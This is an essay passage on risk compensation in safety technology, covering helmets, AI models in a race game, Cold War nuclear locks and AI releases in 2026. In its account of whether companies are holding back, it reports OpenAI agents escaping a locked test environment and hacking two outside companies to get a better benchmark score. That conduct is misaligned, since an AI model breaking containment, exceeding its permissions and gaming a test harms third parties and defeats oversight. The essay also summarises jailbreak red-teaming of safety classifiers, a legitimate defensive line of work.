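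Schmidt, Kessler and colleagues (2019), in *Wearing a bike helmet leads to less cognitive control*, tried to replicate the result with 40 people and a different gambling game. Helmet wearers did not take more risk overall, and they scored about the same as the others on a questionnaire about thrill-seeking, where Gamble and Walker had found a clear difference. They chose the riskier gamble about half the time, however risky the alternative was. But with 20 people in each group, the study had less than a 50% chance of detecting an effect as large as the original.

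### AI models playing the same race

Pham and colleagues had AI models play the same race. The table compares the models' choices with those of the human players. The offset, calculated from the rates of Unsafe play, is the share of the safety gain that players would lose if the maximum risk fell from 90% to 60%.

| Player | Unsafe at 10% maximum risk | Unsafe at 60% | Unsafe at 90% | Offset, 90% to 60% |
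|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 64% | 56% | 56% | none |
| GPT-5 nano | 12% | 15% | 15% | 8% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 58% | 50% | 57% | none |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite | 84% | 71% | 63% | 26% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 100% | 80% | 70% | 29% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 72% | 54% | 68% |

Each figure for an AI model comes from only ten races, so small differences mean little. But the three Gemini models clearly took more risk as the danger fell, while the two GPT models showed no such pattern.

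Claude Opus 5 responded most sharply to the maximum risk, choosing Unsafe almost every time when it was lowest and almost never when it was highest. If the maximum fell from 90% to 10%, the model's risk of a setback would therefore rise from almost nothing to nearly 10%. This is the same kind of backfire as in *Safety Not Guaranteed*.

These results don't show how the people who run AI companies would behave, and they may not even show deliberate strategy. Pham and colleagues tested whether one small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, could recall the game's rules and work out how a move changed the state of the race. It was right 97% of the time on the rules but only 22% of the time on the moves. Its choices also depended on irrelevant details. The researchers replaced the words Safe and Unsafe with the letters P and Q, and changing the story around the game then affected the model's choices when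 P meant Safe but not when Q did.

The two GPT models did not play Unsafe consistently more or less often as the number of players rose from three to five. The payoffs also changed with the number of players, so these races don't isolate the effect of having more competitors.

Instructions had a much larger effect. In another set of races, Pham and colleagues described the executives of the competing companies as anything from very cautious to very willing to take risks. The boldest description raised Unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points over the most cautious one, depending on the model. For Gemini 3 Flash, the increase was 63 points, compared with 46 points when the maximum risk fell from 90% to 10%.

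## History: safety devices for nuclear weapons

The rival governments of the Cold War had far more at stake than people playing a game for £2, because a war could have devastated both sides. In the 1960s, the United States began putting locks on its nuclear weapons. If the locks made American leaders bolder, those leaders might have sent more weapons abroad, kept more of them ready to fire, or let more commanders decide when to use them.

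### Always and never

American leaders wanted nuclear weapons that would always work when the president ordered their use, even after a devastating attack, and would never explode by accident or without permission. Historians call this the always/never dilemma. *Sagan on the always/never dilemma with nuclear weapons* quotes the political scientist Scott Sagan, who judges that the military managed it worse than people knew at the time, but better than they should have expected.

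Safety and readiness can conflict. A bomb on a runway with its crew standing by is ready within minutes, but it is easier to steal or use without orders. The Joint Chiefs of Staff doubted that any single device could increase both safety and readiness.

Permissive action links are devices that guard nuclear weapons against unauthorized use. President Kennedy's science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, described the early versions in a May 1962 memo, included in the White House's *Permissive Links for Nuclear Weapons in NATO* (1962). Most bombs and the warheads of longer-range missiles would get an electromechanical lock that needed a number code. On bombs that couldn't easily be fitted with one, a combination lock would cover the socket for an arming plug, and crews would keep the plugs in safes built to self-destruct.

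Wiesner expected that the locks would probably stop a deranged individual, and that they would deter troops from firing without orders in a crisis. They would not reliably stop a group that had captured a weapon and had time to work on it.

Other devices protect weapons from accidents such as fires and plane crashes. In a "one-point safe" weapon, an explosion that starts at a single point in the conventional explosive should not cause a nuclear explosion. Later designs added a "strong link", which keeps the firing circuit open until it receives a unique signal, and a "weak link", which fails early in a fire and disables the weapon.

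Strong and weak links arrived in the late 1970s, too late to explain one of the riskiest Cold War practices, keeping nuclear-armed bombers in the air around the clock. The United States stopped these flights in 1968, after a bomber carrying four hydrogen bombs crashed in Greenland, and did not resume them once it had safer bombs. By then it also had plenty of missiles that could survive an attack, so it needed the flights less. One-point safety is a less clear case, because designers were already working on it when the flights began.

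### Dating the locks

Permissive action links are easier to date against the decisions they might have influenced.

| Date | Decision |
|---|---|
| 1952–1958 | The United States sends nuclear weapons to bases around the world |
| May 1957 | Eisenhower authorises rules for commanders to use nuclear weapons in an emergency |
| Late 1959 | Eisenhower approves the detailed instructions |
| January 1961 | Large new shipments for NATO allies stop |
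| Spring 1962 | Kennedy decides to resume them |
| June 1962 | Kennedy orders locks for all NATO nuclear weapons in Europe |
| August 1964 | Planned completion of the locks |

The locks can't have caused the first wave of dispersal or Eisenhower's decision to delegate authority, because the locks came later. The U.S. Department of Defense's *History of the Custody and Deployment of Nuclear Weapons* (1978) places that dispersal in the 1950s. According to the National Security Archive's *First Documented Evidence That U.S. Presidents Predelegated Nuclear Weapons Release Authority* (1998), Eisenhower approved instructions in late 1959 that let top commanders respond quickly with nuclear weapons in specified emergencies, such as an attack in which nobody could reach the president.

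Eisenhower worried about losing control. Between the 1957 authorisation and the 1959 instructions, he discussed with officials how to stop senior commanders from passing their authority further down, for example to the head of the Seventh Army in Europe. The National Security Archive notes that the same discussion opened with plans to disperse weapons so that commanders in the field could reach them more easily. Eisenhower accepted these risks before locks for the weapons were available.

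### Did the promise of locks end Kennedy's pause?

The 1962 warhead shipments are the best candidate for risk compensation, because Kennedy had paused shipments before then. About 500 warheads had gone to Europe before the pause. Kennedy then approved roughly 1,000 more, which would bring the number positioned for allied forces to about 1,580 by July. Deputy Defense Secretary Roswell Gilpatric explained the decision to members of Congress on 1 May at the *White House Briefing for Joint Committee on Atomic Energy* (1962).

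Kennedy had also given top priority to installing permissive links, starting with the Jupiter missiles. But when the committee's chairman asked about timing, Gilpatric said the warheads would go to Europe before the links were in place.

That order of events doesn't rule out risk compensation, because a leader can respond to a safety device as soon as he expects to have it. The National Security Archive says that Kennedy and his national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, stopped the shipments until plans for the locks were under way. Gilpatric said that the Defense Department had considered new measures to protect the weapons before it proposed resuming shipments. If the promise of locks did persuade Kennedy, the risk rose before the locks were in place. Many of the extra weapons could have spent up to two years in Europe without locks.

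Gilpatric gave other reasons, though. The United States had already sold its allies aircraft and missiles that needed nuclear warheads, and he conceded that it had done things in the wrong order. Officials feared that refusing the warheads would look like bad faith and damage the alliance. NATO's commander also wanted his own forces to be able to strike Soviet targets, even though American forces based elsewhere already covered about 90% of them.

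These commitments probably explain most of the decision, and the promised locks made it easier to defend. Kennedy also showed restraint by sending no weapons for Turkish strike aircraft and keeping hydrogen bombs off American and allied planes on quick-reaction alert.

This rough calculation assumes that every warhead carried the same risk of unauthorised use. With 1,580 warheads instead of 500, the locks would have had to cut the risk per warhead by 68% to return the total risk to its earlier level. If they cut it by 90%, the total would have fallen by 68%, so the extra warheads would have offset about 24% of the reduction possible with 500 warheads. But this counts as risk compensation only if the locks were the reason for sending the extra warheads. If Kennedy would have sent them anyway, the locks removed 90% of the risk and there was no offset.

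Wiesner's memo supports the view that the locks reduced danger without much expense or loss of military usefulness. He thought they would not make the weapons less reliable, and he estimated that the largest programme, which Kennedy chose, would cost about $23 million. Headquarters could also release the codes to the American custodian in the field, which would make a weapon as ready to use as it had been without the lock.

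That flexibility had a drawback, because once the custodian had the code, the weapon would be under no tighter control than one without a lock. If commanders released codes early in a crisis, they would lose much of the protection just when soldiers were under the most strain. The benefit of a lock therefore depended on who held the code and when, which a count of installed locks would not show.

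The government gave the NATO programme the highest national priority in March 1963, as the U.S. National Security Council's *Assignment of Highest National Priority to Project PAL* (1963) records. It moved more slowly on locks for Minuteman, a long-range missile. In August 1963, the U.S. Department of Defense's *Permissive link for Minuteman* (1963) put off a decision until officials had studied a feasibility report. Minuteman missiles were already on alert by then, so the government was willing to field a major weapon without this kind of lock. But these missiles were in silos in the United States under American crews, which makes them a poor comparison for bombs at allied airfields.

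No better comparison exists, and a handful of decisions by one government can't show how much extra risk-taking offsets safety gains on average. Still, the dates of the records can rule out some causes, and the records show what officials said to each other in private. They are enough to reject the idea that locks led the United States to disperse its weapons in the first place, but locks may have had a smaller effect on the decision to send more.

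### Overcompensation in organisations

Sagan suggests how safety devices could make an organisation bolder without any leader deciding to accept more risk. In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), he warns that adding guards at nuclear sites could make the sites less secure. His broader subject is redundancy, the use of backups in case one part fails. Farnam Street's *An Introduction to the Mental Model of Redundancy (with examples)* reproduces much of his argument.

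Sagan describes three ways that adding backups can make a system less safe, and only one involves taking more risk. One of the other two is that an added part can cause the whole system to fail. In his example of aircraft engines, Sagan assumes that 40% of engine failures destroy the other engines too, perhaps by starting a fire. Suppose each engine also has a 10% chance of failing. The chance of losing all power is then 10% with one engine, 8.2% with two and 11.5% with three. The third engine makes the plane more dangerous even though the pilot flies as before.

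People may also do less because they expect others to do the work. Sagan calls this social shirking, and it is similar to crowding out. He also describes risk compensation within an organisation, which he calls overcompensation. Managers are under pressure to produce as well as to be safe, so when safety improves, they may use the improvement to produce more.

His main example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart after its launch in January 1986. Two rubber rings, a primary and a backup, sealed a joint in the booster rocket. The night before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the booster, warned that cold weather might stop the primary ring from sealing in time. Four senior managers at first supported a delay, but changed their minds after a NASA official reminded them of the backup. The cold affected both rings, and both failed.

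Other accounts of the disaster put more weight on political pressure to launch, or on rules that had gradually led NASA to accept a dangerous design. Sagan objects that pressure alone doesn't explain the decision, since officials openly discussed the cold that night, and that the rules don't explain why nobody pushed harder for a delay. His account can be combined with either of the others. The managers were under pressure to launch, and the backup gave them a reason to think they could do so safely. They wrongly believed the backup would work in the cold, so the case is also one of overconfidence.

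How often this happens is less clear. Ghaffarzadegan's *How a System Backfires* (2008) simulates a site that keeps adding guards until security seems adequate. Overcompensation alone did not make security worse, but it left the site more vulnerable to infiltrators among its own guards, and those infiltrators made the policy backfire. An earlier version of the paper reports that one critic, Yellman, thought Sagan overemphasised the pitfalls of redundancy. The simulation can show which of Sagan's mechanisms would be strong enough to cause harm under chosen assumptions, but it contains no data from real nuclear sites.

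### Helping a rival make its weapons safer

The United States also had to decide whether to make its enemies' weapons safer. *The Security Governance Challenge of Emerging Technologies* (Trager, 2022) notes that the United States shared permissive action link technology with the Soviet Union to prevent unauthorised use. The United States had a selfish reason to help, because an accidental Soviet launch could have killed millions of Americans.

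In *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons*, his debate with Kenneth Waltz, Sagan favours sharing technology that makes weapons safer without making them readier to use. He fears that broader help could be highly counterproductive if it convinced new nuclear states that they could safely keep large arsenals on high alert. He would rather they kept few weapons, stored the parts separately and put civilians in charge of the warheads.

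This is a forecast of risk compensation between states, and Sagan gives no example of it happening. But his recommendation has the same advantage as a speed limit in the race models. If a state keeps its warheads apart from its missiles, it can't use a better lock as a reason to put its weapons on alert.

Sharing safety devices can also reveal secrets. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, has studied why the United States shared locks with the Soviet Union but refused similar help to China in the 1990s. He attributes the difference to how much contact a transfer requires. One government can describe the idea of a simple lock to another without revealing much. A more advanced lock is part of the weapon's electronics, as Wiesner proposed in 1962. Helping a rival build one could require long exchanges between weapons designers, who might reveal how the weapons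 work.

The refusal did not reflect a general lack of contact. In *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation*, Hecker (2026) recalls that the United States and China began working together on nuclear science, nuclear power and civil nuclear safety soon after relations opened in the early 1970s. China was far behind and eager to learn.

Ding's work on civil technology suggests that a rival can become much safer with outside help. In an interview with Schmidt Sciences, which supports his research, he said that China often leads the world on measures of aviation and nuclear power safety. He gives much of the credit to international industry associations. One airline's crash can harm the reputation of every airline, so he thinks the stronger companies have good reason to help the weaker ones. Companies also share accident data more willingly when only their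 peers will see it.

These successes don't show whether China took more risk in response. A country with safer reactors may build more of them, and a low accident rate per reactor wouldn't reveal that. Building more may be worthwhile in civil nuclear power, since the extra reactors produce electricity. But a larger nuclear arsenal on higher alert would threaten the country that had provided the help.

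### What rivals could share about AI

Trager takes the locks as a model for AI. He suggests that once countries have agreed on global standards, they could develop similar technology to support AI regulation. He also suggests that technical standards could help stop people from turning commercial AI into weapons. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) draws on the same history but is more cautious. It warns that helping China make its AI safer might also help China build more capable AI. RAND suggests it may be safer to avoid technical cooperation and work on risk management protocols or incident reporting instead.

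Matched safety research strengthens restraint in Gan's model of a pause between two countries, but those countries have already stopped advancing capabilities. RAND is considering countries that are still competing, which could use a shared safety method to go faster.

RAND is concerned that a rival will learn how to build better systems. Risk compensation raises a second concern, that the rival will deploy systems it could already build but had been afraid to use. A safety method can therefore be dangerous even if it doesn't help the rival build better systems.

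| What rivals share | Would it make a rival's AI more capable? | Could it make a rival bolder? |
|---|---|---|
| Reports of accidents and near misses | Very little | Unlikely, since they usually reveal danger |
| Tests that detect dangerous behaviour | Somewhat, if developers use them to improve systems | Yes, if a system passes |
| Locks against unauthorised use | Very little | Yes, by making wide deployment seem safe |
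| Methods for aligning powerful systems | Often, because they make systems more useful | Yes |
| Ways to verify an agreed limit | Very little, if inspectors protect secrets | Unlikely while the limit holds |

Incident reports and verification look best on both counts. A lock for AI systems is the closest match to the nuclear case. A rival might learn nothing about building AI from it, but a government that trusted the lock could give powerful systems to many more military units, much as Kennedy sent more warheads to Europe when locks for them were still on the way.

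Alignment methods are the hardest to judge. They could prevent the disaster that both sides fear most, but in the race models, helping the side that is behind can either raise or lower the risk. Making help conditional on restraint, as in Stafford and Trager's knowledge-sharing pact, can limit the danger, but it requires a way to check what the rival deploys.

Incident reporting is difficult too. Ding points out that the nuclear industry formed its worldwide operators' association only after Chernobyl, and that AI has had no comparable disaster to push companies into sharing what they know. Reporting habits also differ between countries. In Chinese aviation, people were afraid to report mistakes, and Ding's early interviews suggest that the authorities overcame this fear by punishing those who failed to report.

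RAND argues for starting contacts between experts early, because the history of the locks suggests that experts who already know each other can make later cooperation possible. Such contacts can survive a political break, at least for a time. The United States and China jointly opened a nuclear security centre outside Beijing ten years ago. Competition between the two countries has since derailed official cooperation, according to NTI (2026), a nonprofit that works on nuclear threats, but experts from both sides still met at the centre in July 2026.

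## Observation: what AI developers and governments did as safety methods improved

The evidence about AI consists mostly of announcements, essays and interviews meant for the public, whereas historians of the nuclear locks can read private memos in which officials explained their reasons to each other. If developers compensate for better safety methods, we should see a method improve and then a more capable system reach people sooner or more widely. This has happened, but each time the company also had commercial reasons to go ahead.

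### Human feedback and the first chatbots

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of a language model's answers, a second model learns to predict which answer they will prefer, and the developer trains the first model to give answers that the second one scores highly. Researchers developed the technique partly to align AI systems. OpenAI used it to train ChatGPT, which it released in November 2022.

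Trammell offers this as a possible example of risk compensation. The technique makes AI more reliable, so it may have made some companies comfortable releasing more capable models than they would have otherwise. He presents no data, but history gives the idea some support. Companies had reason to fear releasing an unreliable chatbot, since Microsoft had withdrawn Tay within a day in 2016 after users got it to post racist messages. In November 2021, OpenAI dropped the waiting list for its GPT-3 model and credited its progress on safety, including models better at following instructions.

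The main objection is that training on human feedback also made the models much more useful. In OpenAI's tests, people preferred a small model trained this way to the original GPT-3, which was more than 100 times as large. A company that didn't care about safety would also have adopted the technique and released the better product.

Paul Christiano, who helped develop the technique, gave another reply in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023). He argued that companies would have found another way to make their models useful. In his view, holding the technique back would at best have hidden the models' abilities for a while, and progress would have been more abrupt when somebody caught up.

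Anthropic provides a rough comparison. It had trained its chatbot, Claude, with human feedback by the summer of 2022, but didn't release it until March 2023, after ChatGPT had become a success. OpenAI and Anthropic had much the same safety method but made different choices, so the method alone didn't determine when a chatbot came out. Competition probably explains more of the rush that followed ChatGPT. Human feedback also mostly relieved fears of offensive or useless answers, since nobody had much reason to think the chatbots of 2022 could cause a catastrophe.

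### Mythos and Fable

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic revealed that its model Claude Mythos Preview could find and exploit security flaws that had gone unnoticed in widely used software for nearly two decades, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. Because the model was dangerous, the company gave access only to a limited group of cyber defenders and makers of critical software. It hoped to offer models this powerful to everyone, but only once it had safeguards that could reliably prevent misuse.

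Nine weeks later, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public. Separate AI systems called classifiers monitor what Fable's users ask. If they detect a request about hacking, biology or chemistry, or an attempt to copy the model's abilities into a competing model, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead. This happens in fewer than 5% of sessions. On the day it released Fable, Anthropic also released Claude Mythos 5, but only to approved organisations. Mythos is the same underlying model with some of the safeguards removed.

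Fable 5 and Mythos 5 had the same abilities, price and launch date, and faced the same competitors, but Anthropic released only the one with full safeguards to the public. Revenue, computing power and competition can't easily explain that difference, so the safeguards seem to have determined how widely Anthropic released each model.

The comparison doesn't explain why the public release came in June. Anthropic had good commercial reasons to move quickly. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported that Fable cost twice as much as the company's Opus models, and by Anthropic's account it beat competing models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind on every benchmark. It was also less than half the price of Mythos Preview, and Anthropic limited subscribers' access because it wasn't sure it had enough computing capacity. The company openly accepted overly broad safeguards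 so that it could release Fable sooner. Nobody can know what it would have done in June without the classifiers. It might have waited, or a rival's release might have pushed it to go ahead with weaker ones.

What happened to net risk is harder to judge, and the answer may differ between kinds of danger. For deliberate misuse, the safeguards did well in early tests:

- Outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, a trick that gets around the safeguards on almost any request, and found none.
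- One external partner tried single requests for help with cyberattacks, some of them disguised with 30 publicly known tricks, and Fable complied with none.
- The UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards a universal jailbreak in a short initial test.

Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to prevent every universal jailbreak, and aims to make them slow and costly enough that it can catch attackers before they do much harm. But a public release reaches far more attackers. If 1,000 times as many had a chance to use the model, the safeguards would have to stop 99.9% of the misuse to keep the total where it was. Mythos Preview had gone only to selected defenders, so the risk of misuse was probably very low before the public release, which probably raised it.

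Keeping the model restricted wouldn't have kept that risk low forever, because other developers were also improving their models. The nine weeks gave defenders time to find and fix flaws before the public had a model this capable, and the public release then gave many more defenders a strong tool. If a less careful company was about to release a similar model, releasing Fable may have added little danger.

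The classifiers give much less protection against a model that pursues harmful goals of its own. Anthropic found that Mythos 5 misbehaved about as rarely as Opus 4.8 in its automated tests, and expected the same of Fable. But a more capable model could do more damage when it misbehaves, and a public release gives it many more opportunities to do so. Classifiers that make a company more willing to release a model can therefore increase the risk from the model's own misbehavior.

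Anthropic later suspended access to both models and then restored it. A company can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, which makes a mistaken release easier to correct than a mistaken missile launch. Withdrawing the model wouldn't help if somebody had already used it to do something irreversible.

Anthropic also plans to make the safeguards less strict as they improve, so that they block fewer harmless requests. A better classifier can catch more attacks with the same number of false alarms, or catch the same share of attacks with fewer. If the company uses the improvement only to reduce false alarms, customers get the whole benefit and the risk per user stays the same. That would be a full offset in the narrow sense, though a reasonable one if most of the blocked requests come from scientists.

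### Frameworks that allow release

Several companies have written this kind of decision into a general policy. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, as revised in April 2025, the company can deploy a model that reaches a "High" level of dangerous capability only once its safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm.

By design, a better safety method therefore leads directly to the release of a more capable system. The frameworks resemble the risk limits discussed earlier, except that they usually apply to each model separately. If every release carries a 0.5% chance of disaster, which the company considers acceptable, four releases a year add up to about 2% and twelve to about 5.8%. If better methods let the company prepare safeguards faster, it could release more often and raise its total risk without breaking its own rule.

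Some frameworks also let a company relax its safeguards if rivals don't match them. In the 2025 version of its framework, OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to first confirm that the danger had changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly, and make sure the adjustment didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Anthropic's policy had contained a similar clause since October 2024. In February 2026, the company rewrote the policy to separate what it would do alone from what it thought the industry should do.

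These clauses assume that one company's safeguards achieve little if attackers can use a rival's unprotected model instead. This reasoning is fairly convincing for misuse, because an attacker may need only one model, but much weaker for loss of control, because each badly aligned system adds danger whatever the others do. The clauses could also lead two companies to lower their standards in turn, each citing the other as justification, although OpenAI's promise to announce any change would at least make this visible.

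These clauses describe a response to a rival's recklessness, which is different from risk compensation. They are relevant because they make a company's restraint depend on what its rivals do. If one company releases a model sooner because of a safety method, and a rival follows with weaker safeguards, the first company may then have grounds to weaken its own.

Nobody can tell how many releases the frameworks have prevented or encouraged. The companies set their own thresholds and mostly judge for themselves whether a model has crossed them, while under the same pressure from investors and competitors as before. Amodei, the head of Anthropic, argued for binding rules instead in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in June 2026. He wants qualified outsiders to test the most powerful models and the government to be able to block any that pose unacceptable risks, much as aviation regulators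 can ground an unsafe plane. If such a law covered every company in a country, none of them could use a domestic rival's carelessness as an excuse for their own.

### Are the companies holding back?

Better safety methods can lead companies to give up restraint only if the companies were already exercising some. The events of 2026 suggest that they held back particular releases more readily than they slowed development.

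| Date (2026) | Event | What it slowed |
|---|---|---|
| April | Anthropic restricts Mythos Preview | Public release, by about nine weeks |
| July | OpenAI pauses some model development after its agents hack other companies | Development, in part and for a time |
| July | AI company employees sign "Pacing the Frontier" | Nothing yet |
| September | Amodei calls for pacing and commits Anthropic to embedded evaluators | Nothing directly |
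| September | Six companies sign the White House accord | Nothing directly |

OpenAI's pause in training is the best evidence that a frontier developer adjusts its pace to the danger it perceives. In July the company disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a locked testing environment and broken into at least two outside companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to get a better score on a test. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, called it the first security breach he had felt "viscerally", and the company paused some of its training. Reassuring news could presumably lead a developer to speed up.

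The effect was limited, though. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra about six weeks after disclosing the breach. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reported that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote around the same time that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer. OpenAI may have finished most of the work on Astra before the breach, so the release doesn't prove that the company ignored it, but it suggests that fear wasn't keeping OpenAI far below its ceiling.

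More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed the petition, including Pachocki, Amodei and Meta's chief scientist, according to Fortune (2026). They wrote that competition puts every company and country under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for pacing automated AI development, but didn't ask anyone to slow down yet.

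According to one count, reproduced in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* by the blogger thezvi, 9.8% of Anthropic's employees signed the petition, as did 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's. OpenAI and Anthropic also endorsed it as companies. Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thought it still understated the danger. He compared the signatories to engineers who disagree about whether a bridge will collapse and announce that it could greatly improve commutes. The petition's mild wording makes it hard to know how much any of them would slow down.

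In *Import AI 458* (Clark, 2026), Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark wrote in May that slowing down would probably be good if the world could do it elegantly, but that without global coordination development would continue at breakneck speed. People who believe this are already taking more risk than they would like. In terms of the race models, their companies are close to the ceiling, so a safety method that arrived now should mostly make development safer.

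That could change if the companies adopted the pacing that Amodei called for in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). They would then be holding back, and a safety method that looked better than it was could lead all of them to speed up together.

Amodei proposed three steps. The first was for each company to give outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access, which Anthropic committed to do on its own. The second was to limit the pace of progress, which would require companies in democratic countries to coordinate, with government support. The third was to coordinate with authoritarian governments. Altman quickly committed to embedded evaluators as well, and Elon Musk wrote that "Dario is right", as ABC News' *Anthropic CEO says AI industry needs to slow down for safety* (2026) reported.

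He also said he had seen little point in a pause in 2023 because the models were too weak then to deceive people or act coherently in the world, so researchers couldn't have learned much about those dangers by studying them. He thinks an extra year or two would be far more useful now. If he's right, giving up restraint would do more harm the closer AI gets to being dangerous.

Commercial interest could also explain all this. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei asked the industry to slow down. A slowdown might help the leader stay ahead. Karpf accepts that the concern may be genuine but doesn't think the industry should regulate itself. The two motives are hard to separate because either could lead a company to call for a slowdown. A company would give better evidence of genuine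 concern if it slowed down to its own clear disadvantage, but in September Amodei offered to slow down only together with others.

In November he went further, outlining legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that would include a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors. This limit would stop companies from using a new safety method to develop AI faster, unless lawmakers raised the limit in response. He still rejected a complete pause, because he thinks it is possible to build AI safely and doesn't want authoritarian states to build it first.

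### Are governments holding back?

President Trump rejected the calls for a slowdown within days. He gave two main reasons, which have different implications for risk compensation. According to MPR News' *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026), one was that the warnings were exaggerated and came from "negative forces". A government that sees little danger isn't holding back out of fear, so better safety methods shouldn't lead it to take more risk.

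The other reason was competition with China. *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) describes Trump as treating leadership in AI as central to that contest. A government with this motive might press ahead even if it accepted the warnings, much like the hostile states in *Safety Not Guaranteed*. Both reasons suggest that the federal government had little restraint left to give up in September 2026. It had shown some earlier in the year, when the Mythos disclosure led it to act as a gatekeeper for powerful models.

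On 29 September, Trump and executives from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Trump called the accord morally binding. It creates no new legal requirements, and the controls and audits the companies promised are voluntary (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

A voluntary safety pact like the one Trump and AI CEOs signed could create a false sense of security. Trump called it "a form of protection", and on the same day he repeated his support for building data centres quickly, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). He had supported the data centres before the pact existed, so the pact can't have been the reason for his support, and this isn't a case of risk compensation.

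The companies didn't slow down that day either. Basu (2026) reported in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that OpenAI presented new products, including a personal assistant designed to work more independently. OpenAI must have planned that event well before the signing. Altman said OpenAI would delay going public until it could make safety decisions with confidence, though it was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors. Amodei called the accord only "a start".

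State politicians wanted more. In a letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026), the lawmakers behind what they called the country's three strongest state laws on frontier AI asked the companies to immediately agree on a pacing framework. They wanted it to last until progress on alignment and safety had clearly overtaken the race for capability. In a September poll, 55% of Americans also thought it would be good to slow AI development.

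Chinese leaders have also spoken of balancing development with safety, as Premier Li Qiang did in July 2025 when he proposed a global organisation for cooperation on AI. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies signed voluntary safety commitments that included testing their models for dangers. These statements resemble the White House accord more than a promise to slow down, and they don't show whether any Chinese company has delayed a model out of fear.

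The Fable approach is also hard for many Chinese companies to copy because they often publish their models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, so that anyone can download and run the model. A classifier on the developer's servers can't protect a model running on somebody else's computer, and the developer can't withdraw that model later. To justify this kind of release, a safety method would need to be much more reliable, because the company couldn't correct a mistake.

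The two governments have taken one modest step together by setting up a hotline for reporting AI incidents. Such a hotline is one of the safer things for rivals to share. Amodei praised the hotline in November.

### When only careful companies adopt a safety method

Some people who work on AI safety made a different argument in 2026. They worry that without regulation, safety research could put the most reckless company in front. Cautious companies would adopt costly new safety methods and slow down, while reckless ones would ignore the methods and pull ahead. Investors would then favour the leaders, whose better models would also help them build the next generation faster.

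Risk could rise in this way even if no company became more reckless. Suppose a cautious company and a reckless one are equally likely to win a race. The chance of catastrophe is 5% if the cautious company wins and 20% if the reckless one does, so the total risk is 12.5%. A new method then halves the cautious company's risk to 2.5% but slows it down. If its chance of winning falls to 35%, the total risk rises to 13.9%. The method reduces the total only if the cautious company keeps at least a 43% chance of winning.

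The argument depends on the safety method being expensive. Human feedback spread quickly because it improved the product, and such a method could help a cautious company win. Safety can still hurt a company in other ways. In 2026, the US government designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after a dispute with the Defense Department. The designation threatened the company's business with federal contractors.

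Amodei replies that companies can also compete to be more responsible, which he calls a "Race to the Top". Other companies can adopt published safety methods, and they also compete for staff. When people join Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. After a few candidates do this, he says, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He admits this works best for the company in the lead, and that being in the lead also speeds up the whole field.

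His evidence is mostly his own experience, and he has an interest in the conclusion. But the record so far doesn't match the pessimistic prediction very well. Anthropic presents itself as the careful company, and in September 2026 even a critic like Karpf thought it was ahead. It may be ahead because it is good at building AI for reasons unrelated to safety, or because its precautions haven't yet slowed it much.

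Embedded evaluators spread as Amodei would expect: OpenAI promised to adopt them almost as soon as Anthropic did. They also require little sacrifice compared with slowing down. The pessimistic argument concerns measures that could make a company lose its lead, and Amodei's own plan relies on companies and governments to coordinate limits on the pace of progress.
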